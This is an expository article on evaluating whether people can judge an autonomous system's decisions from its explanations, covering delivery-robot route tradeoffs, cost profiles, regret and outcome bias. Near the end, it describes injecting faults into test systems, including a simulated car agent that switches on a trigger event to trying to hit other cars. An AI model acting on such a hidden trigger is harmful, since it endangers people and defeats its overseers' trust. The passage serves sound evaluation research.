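# Testing whether people can tell if an autonomous system decided well after reading its explanation

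## What it means to judge an autonomous system's decision from an explanation

A delivery robot has to carry a package across an office building. The direct route runs through a cluttered corridor and past private offices, and a longer one runs through public areas. The robot takes the longer route. It explains that the direct route would have saved five minutes, but that this was not worth adding 0.4 expected collisions and disturbing more people. The person waiting for the package reads the explanation and has to judge whether the robot chose well.

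The robot and its figures come from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), which presents a planner that writes explanations of this kind. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.) An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include robots that plan their own routes, online services that reconfigure themselves under load, and software agents that book travel. Their decisions often trade one benefit against another, and some of these systems now explain the tradeoff. Researchers can test whether the explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones by showing them a mixture of both and counting how often they judge correctly.

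### The basic terms

The explainee is the person to whom the system gives the explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of "explanation" and merges them into one. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps someone who represents a target group understand a matter, in a context and with a goal. In the robot's case, the matter is the choice of the long route, the target group is people who receive packages, and the goal is that they can tell whether the route was right. The goal matters because a sentence that reassures a visitor who meets the robot in the corridor may be useless to a recipient judging the route.

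Leue and colleagues then tighten the definition, so that information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably contributes to understanding. That is a sensible requirement for a product, but a tester needs the looser definition, because one purpose of a test is to find out what happens when the explanation is wrong or useless, and the strict definition excludes those cases. Measuring a contribution to understanding also requires saying what understanding consists of. Leue and colleagues treat it as having one or more abilities, which range from recognising content through assessing it to designing it. Anyone who claims that an explanation produced understanding therefore has to name the ability, which here is the ability to judge a decision.

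A quality attribute is a property by which people value a decision. The robot has three: travel time, safety and intrusiveness. Sukkerd and colleagues measure time in minutes and safety as an expected number of collisions. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, so the designer grades each location as not intrusive, somewhat intrusive or very intrusive. Two reasonable people can disagree about the long route because there is no generally accepted formula for converting one attribute into another.

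A decision-quality judgement is an explainee's verdict on whether a decision was good, given after someone has fixed the right verdict, called the reference answer, by a stated standard. Sukkerd and colleagues collected such judgements by giving participants a set of priorities and asking whether the robot's plan was the best available option under them.

Participants judge the decision, not its outcome. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The robot can be unlucky too, taking the safer route and still hitting a chair. Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a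 success, so a tester should tell participants plainly that they are judging the choice.

### Four measures that often stand in for the judgement

Researchers often ask explainees questions that are easier than whether the system decided well: whether they like the explanation, whether they feel they understand, whether they trust the system, or what it will do next. Each answer is useful for some purpose. But suppose the package holds medicine that a patient needs at once, the corridors are nearly empty, and a bump would do little harm. By the recipient's priorities, saving five minutes now matters more than avoiding 0.4 of a light collision, so the long route is a bad decision.

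The recipient may still like the explanation because it is short and polite and includes numbers. She may also feel that she understands it, and in a sense she does, because she could tell a colleague that the robot went around to avoid collisions. But judging the decision also requires comparing that reason with what matters this evening, and she can feel that she understands the explanation without noticing that she has skipped this step. If the robot has served her well for months, she will say that she trusts it, which is a fair judgment of its past service but not an assessment of this decision.

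Someone can predict a system's decisions without being able to tell whether they are good, though prediction looks more like a real test because a prediction can turn out wrong. After a few explanations, the recipient may learn that the robot always takes five minutes longer to avoid 0.4 collisions. She can then predict its route every time, including when the route is a mistake, without knowing whether the rule suits the case.

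These measures can also give conflicting results, as Winikoff (2026) found in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. (BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, which give the reason the system chose one option rather than an alternative, and a third saw none. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, the full version in two others and neither clearly in the rest, but contrastive explanations produced higher trust than full ones in both systems.

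Winikoff also asked participants whether the system "did what it should in this case", which is close to asking whether it decided well. In two of the six scenarios, people who had seen no explanation answered more positively than people who had seen the full one. These results do not establish whether the full explanations damaged judgement, because the systems behave sensibly in all six scenarios. For example, the robot mixes by hand because it has no mixer, and the drone heads for a charging station because its battery is low. A participant who always says yes is therefore right every time, so a higher score may reflect either better judgement or goodwill towards the system.

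### The four possible results

To separate judgement from goodwill a tester has to include bad decisions, and then each verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Explainee judges it good | Explainee judges it bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision was good** | Correct acceptance: the detour spares a crowded corridor and the recipient approves | Wrong rejection: the same detour, and the recipient calls it a waste of time |
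| **Decision was bad** | Wrong acceptance: the detour delays urgent medicine and the recipient approves | Correct rejection: the recipient sees that the direct route was better |

Over-trust means judging bad decisions to be good because one trusts the system more than its decisions warrant. Under-trust means judging good decisions to be bad because one trusts the system less than its decisions warrant. Both definitions include a cause, but the table shows only verdicts. The recipient might wrongly approve the medicine run because she made an arithmetic mistake, or because the explanation left out that the corridors were empty. Wrong acceptances are therefore a reason to suspect over-trust, but establishing it requires a comparison between groups.

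*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, condenses such a table into two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Suppose the recipient judges twenty of the robot's decisions, ten of them bad. If she approves them all, her rates are 100% and 0%. A colleague who accepts eight of the good ones and catches seven of the bad ones has rates of 80% and 70%. A single percentage of correct judgments can hide this difference or even reverse the ranking. If only two of the twenty decisions were bad, approving everything would yield eighteen correct judgments, while the colleague, at the same two rates, would average about sixteen.

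Over-reliance means acting on a system's bad decision or bad advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, but adds that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. The recipient may judge correctly that the route is bad and still let the robot carry on because fetching the package herself would take longer. Somebody who reads the explanation after the delivery can over-trust the robot without over-relying on it, because there is nothing left to act on.

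Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Under the definition they use, relying appropriately means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Judging the quality of a decision involves only the first of these. They excluded studies that measured only behaviour such as how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. On such measures, people who merely comply with a very accurate system will look as if they rely on it well.

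### Why trust is the wrong target

Many researchers value explanations because they expect them to raise trust. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a dozen papers that say so more or less outright, but also cites several experiments in which explanations left trust unchanged or reduced it. The paper distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which this expectation conflates. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does.

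People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. A judge may put great trust in a program that assesses defendants but is racist, which is unwarranted trust. An elderly driver may distrust a navigation system despite knowing that it works reliably, which is failed trust. Kästner and colleagues argue that engineers should put trustworthiness first, partly because they have more control over it. Trust also depends on advertising, past experience and friends' opinions, which designers can do little about.

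More trust in a system is a bad result if the system does not deserve it. Suppose a robot's map is out of date, and half its detours avoid obstacles that were cleared away last year. A recipient who notices this from the explanations and trusts the robot less has benefited from them, but a study that scored explanations by the trust they produce would count them as failures. Explanations can also produce undeserved trust. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) found that plausible explanations raised trust in a program that predicted at random.

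A more careful aim is calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is. Benk and Sokol point out that this presupposes somebody who can say which of the system's outputs were correct. A researcher measuring calibration therefore needs reference answers anyway, and can use them to score people's verdicts directly. Calibrated trust is also too coarse for the recipient's purpose. If the robot chooses good routes 95 times in 100, a person who trusts it to exactly that degree still does not know which five routes were bad.

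Benk and Sokol raise a deeper objection, which applies to tests of decision quality as much as to tests of calibration. They argue that correct answers are available in "small-world" problems, where the options, the possible states of the world and the goals are all known. Many medical and legal decisions are not like that, and experimenters who need correct answers tend to simplify such problems until they have them. The objection seems right as a limit on what a test can cover. It matters very little for the robot, which has a map, a finite set of routes and three attributes, but it would matter much more for a software agent that advises people on changing careers.

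### Who has to judge

Leue and colleagues name consumers, maintenance workers and software developers as possible target groups for a smart coffee machine's explanations. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, distinguish between explanations given during the action, shortly after it, and in a later "forensic" analysis of a complicated failure. Together, the two lists give a fair picture of who needs to judge the robot.

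- **Users** want to know whether the route suited their priorities, and whether to change the robot's settings before the next delivery.
- **Operators**, who may watch a dozen robots at once, have seconds to decide whether to stop one.
- **Developers** need to know whether a bad route came from the wrong weights or the wrong map. A good route reached by luck is no comfort to them.
- **Investigators** arrive after a collision. They already know the outcome and have to judge the choice by what the robot could have known, which is the hiker's problem again.

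People who use autonomous systems need different things from an explanation. In one of Leue and colleagues' examples, an ambulance driver asks a traffic management system for the quickest safe way through a junction and receives live pictures along with the route, so that he can check it. A commuter in a self-driving car gets only a notice that roadworks have made another route faster. Even if a test showed that the ambulance driver could catch a bad route, we would still know little about whether the commuter could.

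### How researchers evaluate explanations now

A June 2026 survey by Beyer and colleagues covers systems that explain themselves. They kept 105 of the 507 studies their search returned and counted 24 as self-explaining, meaning that the system generates and outputs explanations of its own behaviour at runtime. Most of the approaches were still theoretical or conceptual. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluation, formal or informal. Researchers chose whatever measure seemed to suit their case, and many preferred metrics that a program can compute, such as readability, similarity to a baseline, or faithfulness to the system's actual reasoning. Tests with people take time, money and organisation, whereas designers can get a computed score while they are still building the system.

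Those are good reasons. A computed score may show that the robot's stated reason was its real one, which is useful, but it cannot show that a recipient who reads the reason will notice that the route was wrong. Beyer and colleagues also describe the typical user study, in which participants do a task once with explanations and once without. Researchers ask them whether the explanations helped, or record the time and the number of clicks. Time and clicks are objective measures, but a recipient who quickly approves a bad route does well on both.

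Evidence from studies with people is also scarce across explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in a publication database. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run a study with people. The true share is probably higher, since a paper can report a user study without using the search terms, and an earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, put it at one in five. More tellingly, many of the 128 studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, which the robot's recipient could answer without looking at the map.

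## Deciding which decisions count as good

When quality attributes conflict, finding a reference answer requires a rule for trading travel time against collisions and disturbed offices. Two sensible rules can give opposite answers about the same route. Suppose the robot can choose among three routes.

| Route | Travel time (minutes) | Expected collisions | Private areas crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
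| A | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 0.3 | 2 |

### From hard limits to regret

Hard limits are the least demanding standard. A decision is good if the chosen route stays within all of them. If the building's owner allows at most 0.5 expected collisions per delivery, A and C pass and B fails, however urgent the package is. The tester needs to know only the limits and the chosen route's values. The drawback is that C counts as good even though A is quicker, safer and less intrusive.

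Pareto-optimality rules out C. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A and B both qualify, because B is faster and A is better on the other two attributes. The tester now needs a complete list of the options and their values, because C would also look Pareto-optimal if A were missing. But nobody has to say how much a collision matters, so people with very different priorities can accept the result. The standard does not determine whether A or B is right for a particular recipient. It also does not account for hard limits, since B is Pareto-optimal even though it is over the limit. A tester who wants to use both standards should apply the limits first and then compare the remaining routes.

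Choosing between A and B takes a cost profile, which puts a price on one unit of each attribute. The cost of an option x is then a weighted sum:

cost(x) = k₁q₁(x) + k₂q₂(x) + … + kₙqₙ(x)

Here qᵢ(x) is the option's value on attribute i, measured so that lower is better, and kᵢ is the weight per unit, which must be positive. Sukkerd and colleagues' planner minimises a sum of this form. A decision is good under this standard only if no available option has a lower sum. Such a decision is always Pareto-optimal, because an option that is worse than another on some attributes and better on none has a higher sum whatever the weights.

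Two recipients might both value a minute at $1, but the cautious one prices a collision at $10 and a private area at $2, while the easygoing one prices them at $5 and $0.50.

| Route | Cost to the cautious recipient | Cost to the easygoing recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 + $2 + $2 = $14 | $10 + $1 + $0.50 = $11.50 |
| B | $5 + $6 + $6 = $17 | $5 + $3 + $1.50 = $9.50 |
| C | $12 + $3 + $4 = $19 | $12 + $1.50 + $1 = $14.50 |

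Route A is best for the cautious recipient and B for the easygoing one. If the robot takes A and both approve, only the cautious recipient is right, even though both read the same explanation. A involves 0.4 fewer collisions and two fewer private areas than B, but takes five minutes longer. If the values the easygoing recipient places on time and privacy stayed the same, she would have to value a collision at more than $10 before A became the better route for her.

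This standard is harsh on near misses. If one route costs three cents more than another, a tester gains little by expecting people to condemn it, and a tiny error in the prices could reverse the answer. Regret measures how far the choice fell short:

regret(x) = cost(x) − cost of the cheapest available option

A tester can call a decision good if its regret is below a threshold. For the easygoing recipient, A has a regret of $2 and C a regret of $5, so with a threshold of $2.50, A is acceptable and C is not. Requiring the best option means requiring zero regret, so any threshold above zero is more lenient. The tester needs everything the cost profile requires, plus a defensible threshold. A tester can also use regret to treat a $5 mistake as more serious than a $2 one when scoring answers.

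Regret depends on which options are available. If the owner's limit of 0.5 expected collisions applies, B is ruled out for everyone, A becomes the easygoing recipient's best route, and its regret falls from $2 to zero. Regret also depends on the scale of the prices. Multiplying them all by ten would not change any ranking but would turn a regret of $2 into $20, so a fixed threshold makes sense only if the prices are amounts that people would really pay. Otherwise, the tester can state regret as a share of the lowest cost, which for A would be 21%. A loose threshold can also accept an option that nobody should want. With a threshold of $6, for example, C would count as good for both recipients. Requiring Pareto-optimality as well prevents this.

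### Attributes with no natural unit

The formula adds attributes together, but some attributes can't be added directly. Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds: countable events, such as collisions; quantities with a standard unit, such as travel time; and qualities that have no count or standard unit, such as intrusiveness. To include intrusiveness in the sum, the designer has to assign a penalty to each grade of intrusiveness a location can have.

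If the penalties are 0 for a public area, 1 for a semi-private one and 2 for a private one, a route through two semi-private rooms scores the same as a route through one private office. Penalties of 0, 1 and 3 would keep the grades in the same order but make the two rooms preferable, while 0, 2 and 3 would make the office preferable. Nothing about the building determines which set is correct, so a reference answer based on the total depends on numbers that the designer more or less made up.

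Sukkerd and colleagues accept that such a total has no well-defined meaning. Their planner still adds the penalties when it searches for a route, but its explanations give the number of locations at each grade instead of the total, for example five where the robot is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. A tester can do the same with the reference answer by counting each grade separately and giving each its own price, such as the $2 per private area in the example. This lets the recipient decide how much a private office matters instead of inheriting the designer's opinion.

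Many planners use weights that add up to 1 in place of prices, which brings a further problem. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, describe a robot choosing between two paths. One has a length of 3.414, a partly blocked segment (scored 1) and an intrusiveness of 3. The other has a length of 4, a fully blocked segment (scored 2) and no intrusion. To put the attributes on a common scale, they divide each value by the worst value among the possible paths and subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. If only travel time counts, the first path scores higher. With equal weights, the second scores higher, by 0.333 to 0.215.

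Rescaling keeps an attribute with large numbers from dominating the others, but it makes every path's score depend on the worst path on the map. Nobody would take a third path that is as long and as blocked as the second and has an intrusiveness of 6. But adding it to the map makes the first path's intrusiveness only half of the worst value, so the first path's score rises to 0.382 and it beats the second, reversing the reference answer. Prices per unit avoid this because a route's cost depends on that route alone, which is a good reason for testers to prefer them. A tester who has to use weights should at least fix the scales before drawing the maps.

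### Good options that no prices select

Suppose a fourth route, D, takes 8 minutes, with 0.45 expected collisions and 2 private areas. It is Pareto-optimal because it is faster than A and C and has fewer expected collisions and private areas than B. But no set of prices for time, collisions and private areas makes D the cheapest route.

To see why, imagine ten deliveries, six by A and four by B. They average 8 minutes, 0.36 expected collisions and 1.8 private areas. That ties with D on time and is lower on the other two attributes, so the average has a lower weighted sum than D for any positive weights. Since an average can't be lower than both of the numbers in it, at least one of A and B must also have a lower weighted sum than D. On a graph of the options, D sits in a dent between A and B, and minimizing a weighted sum can only select points that stick out.

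This would not matter if the robot could take 60% of A and 40% of B, but it has only one package to deliver. Someone could sensibly want D. It is the only option for a recipient who must have the package within nine minutes and will not accept more than 0.5 expected collisions. The tenth minute is far worse for her than the ninth, which a fixed penalty per minute cannot represent. If the tester relies on a cost profile anyway, D will count as a bad decision for every participant, even those who have thought hardest about what they need.

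Limits can select options that weights cannot. To find the alternatives mentioned in their explanations, Sukkerd and colleagues have the planner set a limit on one attribute and find the cheapest plan below it. With a limit of 0.5 expected collisions, the easygoing recipient's cheapest route is D at $11.25, just ahead of A at $11.50. A tester who wants to include options like D should therefore write some of the participants' priorities as limits. If the priorities are only prices, leaving such options out of the test is cleaner.

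### Whose priorities set the standard

When the robot takes Route B, the recipient gains five minutes, people in three private areas are interrupted, and the owner pays for the dents. Any of them could decide how much weight to give time, interruptions and damage, and no calculation can establish who should. A reasonable rule is to use the priorities of the person on whose behalf the explainee judges. A recipient judges for herself, while an operator who watches a dozen robots is supposed to apply the owner's priorities. Bystanders' interests can be treated as hard limits, so that nobody can sacrifice them for a faster delivery.

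The easiest way to get a known set of priorities is to assign participants cost profiles, as Sukkerd and colleagues did in their experiment. The reference answer is then beyond dispute, but participants have to apply values that may not be their own. Researchers can instead elicit each person's priorities before the test and calculate reference answers from them. This is closer to real use, but it works only if people can say what they want in terms that a planner can use.

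Many people probably cannot state their own preference weights accurately without help. In *What Impact do my Preferences Have?*, Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson gave seven people, mostly software professionals or students, a small map and a set of weights for travel time, safety and privacy, and asked them to work out the best path with pen and paper. Unless a single attribute had all the weight, none of them could explain satisfactorily why a particular path was best. If people cannot tell what a given set of weights implies, we should have little confidence in their first guess at their own.

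OBJUST, the tool that came out of these sessions, lets people see the consequences of their choices as they make them. They use sliders to compare the attributes two at a time, for example setting how much more safety matters than travel time. OBJUST converts the comparisons into weights and draws the best path under those weights next to the paths that would be best for each attribute alone. It lists all their scores and explains in words why the weighted path was chosen. Users who dislike the result can move the sliders and try again.

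All seven people who tried OBJUST strongly agreed that it let them accomplish their tasks, and their explanations of the planner's choices improved from task to task. The study was a pilot without a comparison group, and it did not check whether the final weights matched what people cared about. It still makes sense for a tester to follow the same procedure, letting people see what their stated priorities lead to and revise them before the reference answers are set. The maps for this exercise should differ from the ones in the test. Otherwise participants may adjust their priorities until the robot's decisions look right, leaving no bad decisions for them to catch.

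It may also help to ask people directly how much of one thing they would give up for another. "How much longer would you wait to avoid a collision that was sure to happen?" is a more concrete question than "How important is safety?" If the answer is ten minutes and a minute is worth $1, a collision costs $10.

Experts can disagree about prices even after careful elicitation. If one holds the cautious profile and another the easygoing one, their average prices are $1 a minute, $7.50 a collision and $1.25 a private area. At those prices, A costs $12.75 and B costs $13.25, so the tester would mark everyone who preferred B as wrong because of a 50-cent difference that neither expert believes in.

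When experts disagree about costs, it is better to check first whether the disagreement affects which decision is best. If they agree on $1 per minute and $2 per private area but argue over whether a collision should cost $5 or $50, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because A is better whenever a collision costs more than $2.50. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues automate a broader version of this check. They run a planner many times with different weights, then use statistical methods such as clustering and decision trees to show which weights change the plan.

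Where the answer changes, the tester can use regret to sort the cases. With a threshold of $2.50, Route A is good under both experts' profiles, with regrets of $0 and $2. Route C is bad under both, with a regret of $5 in each. Route B has a regret of $3 under one profile and $0 under the other, so it has no agreed answer. The tester can keep A and C and drop B, or score B separately for each profile. Such disputes are harder to settle in real deployments because often nobody stated any prices before the decision.

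If people can't agree on how to weigh the attributes against each other, they can still judge decisions by hard limits and Pareto-optimality. Some planners instead pick a "knee" solution, a Pareto-optimal option from which a small gain on one attribute would mean a large loss on another. This choice still relies on implicit weights, because what counts as small or large depends on how the designer scaled the attributes. Using Pareto-optimality alone avoids this, but then the only decisions with a firm answer are ones like C, which is worse than A on every attribute. That is a serious limitation, because people may well spot such decisions without understanding the tradeoffs that the robot's explanation is about.

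### Good decisions that turn out badly

All the numbers in the three-route table are estimates made before the robot sets off. If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, a robot on Route A will hit something on about 18% of its trips, and a robot on Route B will finish about 55% of its trips without a collision. Route A is still the right choice for the cautious recipient, even on the trips that end in a collision.

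People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man with chest pain had a bypass operation that would extend his life expectancy by five years but killed 8% of patients. The students read the case twice, far apart in the questionnaire, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful version higher 9%.

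Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had not considered outcomes, but the ratings of all four showed that they had.

One objection is that the students were not biased, because a death might be evidence that the physician had missed something. Baron and Hershey agree that an outcome can legitimately inform a verdict when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not. So they ran an experiment in which 40 people judged decisions about gambles, knowing that a fair roulette wheel determined the outcomes and that the gambler knew no more than they did. One man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his decision 15.1 if the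 gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

Another objection is that people call a decision "bad" when they only mean that it ended badly. In a further experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore used ratings of decision quality only from people who wrote that the outcome should not affect their ratings. The bias remained but was small, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same effect in a much larger sample. They gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. The 409 participants in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* showed a similar gap of 0.73. Even after a failure,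 the average stayed on the "correct" side of the scale, so the outcome may often change how strongly people approve without changing their verdict. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that heard no outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account. The average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said they should not, and those 44 showed the bias too. Participants answered this after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending what they had just done. Still, this finding should worry a tester more than the size of the bias. A tester cannot assume that ordinary participants share the decision theorist's idea of a good decision, or that telling them to ignore the outcome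 will be enough.

All these experiments concern human decision-makers, and outcome bias may be stronger when people judge machines. Hidalgo (2021), in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, reports that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The evidence comes from ratings of how morally wrong an action was. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held an active AI driving assistant much more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, a gap of 1.64 standard deviations, while the human driver's rating barely changed. Both results suggest that outcomes affect judgments of machines more than judgments of humans, but because they concern moral wrongness and responsibility, neither measures outcome bias in judgments of whether a robot decided well.

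Testers should normally not tell participants the outcome. If the explanation gives the relevant probabilities, the outcome of a single trip adds almost no information and demonstrably distorts ratings. If the explanation leaves the probabilities out, a collision may be evidence that the route was riskier than the explanation indicated, but the tester can't tell whether participants inferred the risk from the explanation or from the collision.

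Accident investigators are an exception, because they always know the outcome. A test for them should include the outcome, but the reference answer should not depend on it. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a useful design that pairs poor decisions with good outcomes. If the test also includes sound decisions that ended badly, an investigator who judges only by the outcome will get both kinds wrong.

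### Why a good record is not enough

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that watching a complex system perform over a long period, such as a year, cannot establish whether it decides well. Their report, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, covers how to test military systems before deployment. There are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and actions to test even a representative sample. Statistical sampling does not help, because nobody knows how often each combination will come up in use. The report exempts simple systems such as anti-lock brakes, which react to one easily understood sensor.

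Sparrow and colleagues also argue that when a system does the wrong thing, you cannot tell from its behaviour what went wrong. It may have perceived the world incorrectly, drawn a wrong conclusion from what it perceived, or chosen badly. They use "bad choice" only for a choice that goes against the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct.

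The main example is an Uber test car that had recently killed a pedestrian. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but taken no evasive action. It might have misclassified the pedestrian as a plastic bag, or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger and left the response to the safety driver, because its designers had decided that braking at every alarm would make the car unusable. These were only possibilities, since the official investigation was unfinished, but a roadside observer would have seen the same thing in each case.

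The distinction affects the reference answers. Suppose somebody cleared the corridor on Route B last week, so its true figure is 0.1 expected collisions, but the robot's map still lists 0.6. For the cautious recipient, B actually costs $12 and A costs $14. The robot takes A, which is the best route according to its map but a mistake given the corridor's real condition.

A tester has to say in advance which of the two counts. The fairest standard is what the system could have known when it chose. The detour was a bad decision if the updated map was on the building's server and the robot failed to fetch it, but a good one if a cleaner moved the last box thirty seconds before the robot set off. Developers will want both answers recorded, since a wrong map and wrong priorities need different repairs. Aitken, Frew and colleagues (2024) propose that machines assess their own competence in a similar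 way, with separate scores for factors such as the quality of their model of the world and of the solver that searches it for a plan.

Performance data are excellent for some purposes, and Sparrow and colleagues do not claim they are worthless. A thousand trips on each route would produce about 200 collisions on A and 600 on B, which would show that A is safer. But the data could not show whether avoiding 400 collisions was worth 5,000 extra minutes, because that depends on prices. They also could not show whether the robot had overlooked a better route, because a log records only the routes the robot took.

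The problem of too many combinations is also much less serious for someone testing explainees than for someone approving a weapon. The tester needs reference answers for a few dozen decisions, can set them in a simulated building, and can list every route and calculate its values. However, Sparrow and colleagues say that no theory yet lets anyone assess the quality of decisions in general, as opposed to in a specific scenario. A reference answer therefore holds only for one map, one list of options and one set of priorities, and anyone who publishes results should include all three.

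## Choosing the decisions to show and the question to ask

Natural mistakes make poor test items because a working robot may make few of them, and people can argue about whether each one was a mistake. Researchers usually build a fault into a system instead, so they know what is wrong with it.

### Building in a fault

The simplest method is to plan with the wrong weights. If the robot uses the easygoing recipient's prices for a delivery to the cautious one, it takes Route B, which costs her $17 when Route A would have cost $14. This represents an ordinary fault, in which somebody has set the system's priorities wrongly. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a website that adapts to traffic by adding or removing servers and showing more or less optional content. It uses reinforcement learning, in which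 a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Here the reward is four times a score for user satisfaction, plus twice a score for revenue, plus a score that falls as server costs rise. When traffic grew, the program cut the optional content, which satisfied users and saved on servers but gave up revenue. An engineer who cared more about revenue could fairly call that a bug and change the weights.

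A tester can also train an agent on the wrong goal. In their study of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman. They penalised one agent for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. Real designers sometimes reward the wrong thing by mistake, and the agent can then make decisions that no sensible weighting of goals would produce.

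Damaging the system's perception creates a different kind of fault. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained an agent to play Space Invaders without ever seeing its own ship. Because the agent had learned to cope, it is more like a robot built without a sensor it needs than one whose sensor has just failed. To imitate a sudden change, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained four agents in fixed surroundings, then moved, blocked or removed objects.

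To test whether people can spot faults in a robot's perception, the tester has to give them information that the robot lacks. A robot with an outdated map puts the wrong figures in its explanation, and participants can catch the mistake only if they learn what has changed, for example from a notice that somebody has cleared the corridor.

The last method is to splice two agents together. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) did this with simulated cars on a highway. One agent drives normally until a trigger event, such as being in a particular lane behind another car, and then a second agent takes over and tries to hit other cars. This simulates a bug that appears only under certain conditions, and the tester knows exactly when the behaviour changes.

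None of these methods guarantees that any particular decision is bad. Suppose the robot prices a collision at $5 instead of the cautious recipient's $10 but gets her other prices right. Route A then appears to cost $13 and Route B $14, so the robot still takes A, which is the right route for her. Olson and colleagues' half-blind agent scored almost as well on average as the normal one. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made poor moves even by their own goals. A tester therefore has to calculate the regret of each decision separately. A faulty system's good decisions are worth keeping in the test, because without them a participant who spots the fault could get full marks by rejecting every decision.

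### How hard the cases should be, and how many should be bad

Olson and colleagues tried several faults before they found one that was hard enough to notice. An agent that could not see half the screen played only in the other half. One that could not see bullets spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers. Hiding the barriers from the agent made no difference because it had learned where they were, and an agent that could not see the enemies never learned to play well.

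Obvious blunders such as Route C make poor test items because people catch them with or without an explanation. When a decision involves a real tradeoff, the tester can set the difficulty by changing one figure, such as the number of expected collisions on Route B. For the cautious recipient, Routes A and B are worth the same if B involves 0.3 expected collisions. Taking B is a $1 mistake at 0.4, a $3 mistake at 0.6 and a $7 mistake at 1.0, but at 0.2 B is the better route. People who are weighing the tradeoff should reject B more often as the mistake grows and approve it at 0.2. Someone who rejects B at every figure is probably judging by a general dislike of collisions.

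It is hard to predict how difficult an item will be. Singh and colleagues showed people four failures and asked for the cause of each. Without an explanation, 42% found the cause when an essential object was missing, but only one person in 33 did when the missing object was not essential to the task. With an explanation, the share of correct answers still ranged from 27% to 86%, and leaving out the hardest scenario would have raised the average from 65% to 77%. Results from a few items therefore depend heavily on which items are chosen. A pilot without explanations is an easy way to find the items that everybody or nobody gets right.

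Background knowledge also affects difficulty. Singh and colleagues had their agents make coffee from ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not use common sense. That isolates the effect of the explanation but makes the test less realistic, since the person reading the robot's explanation already knows quite a lot about corridors.

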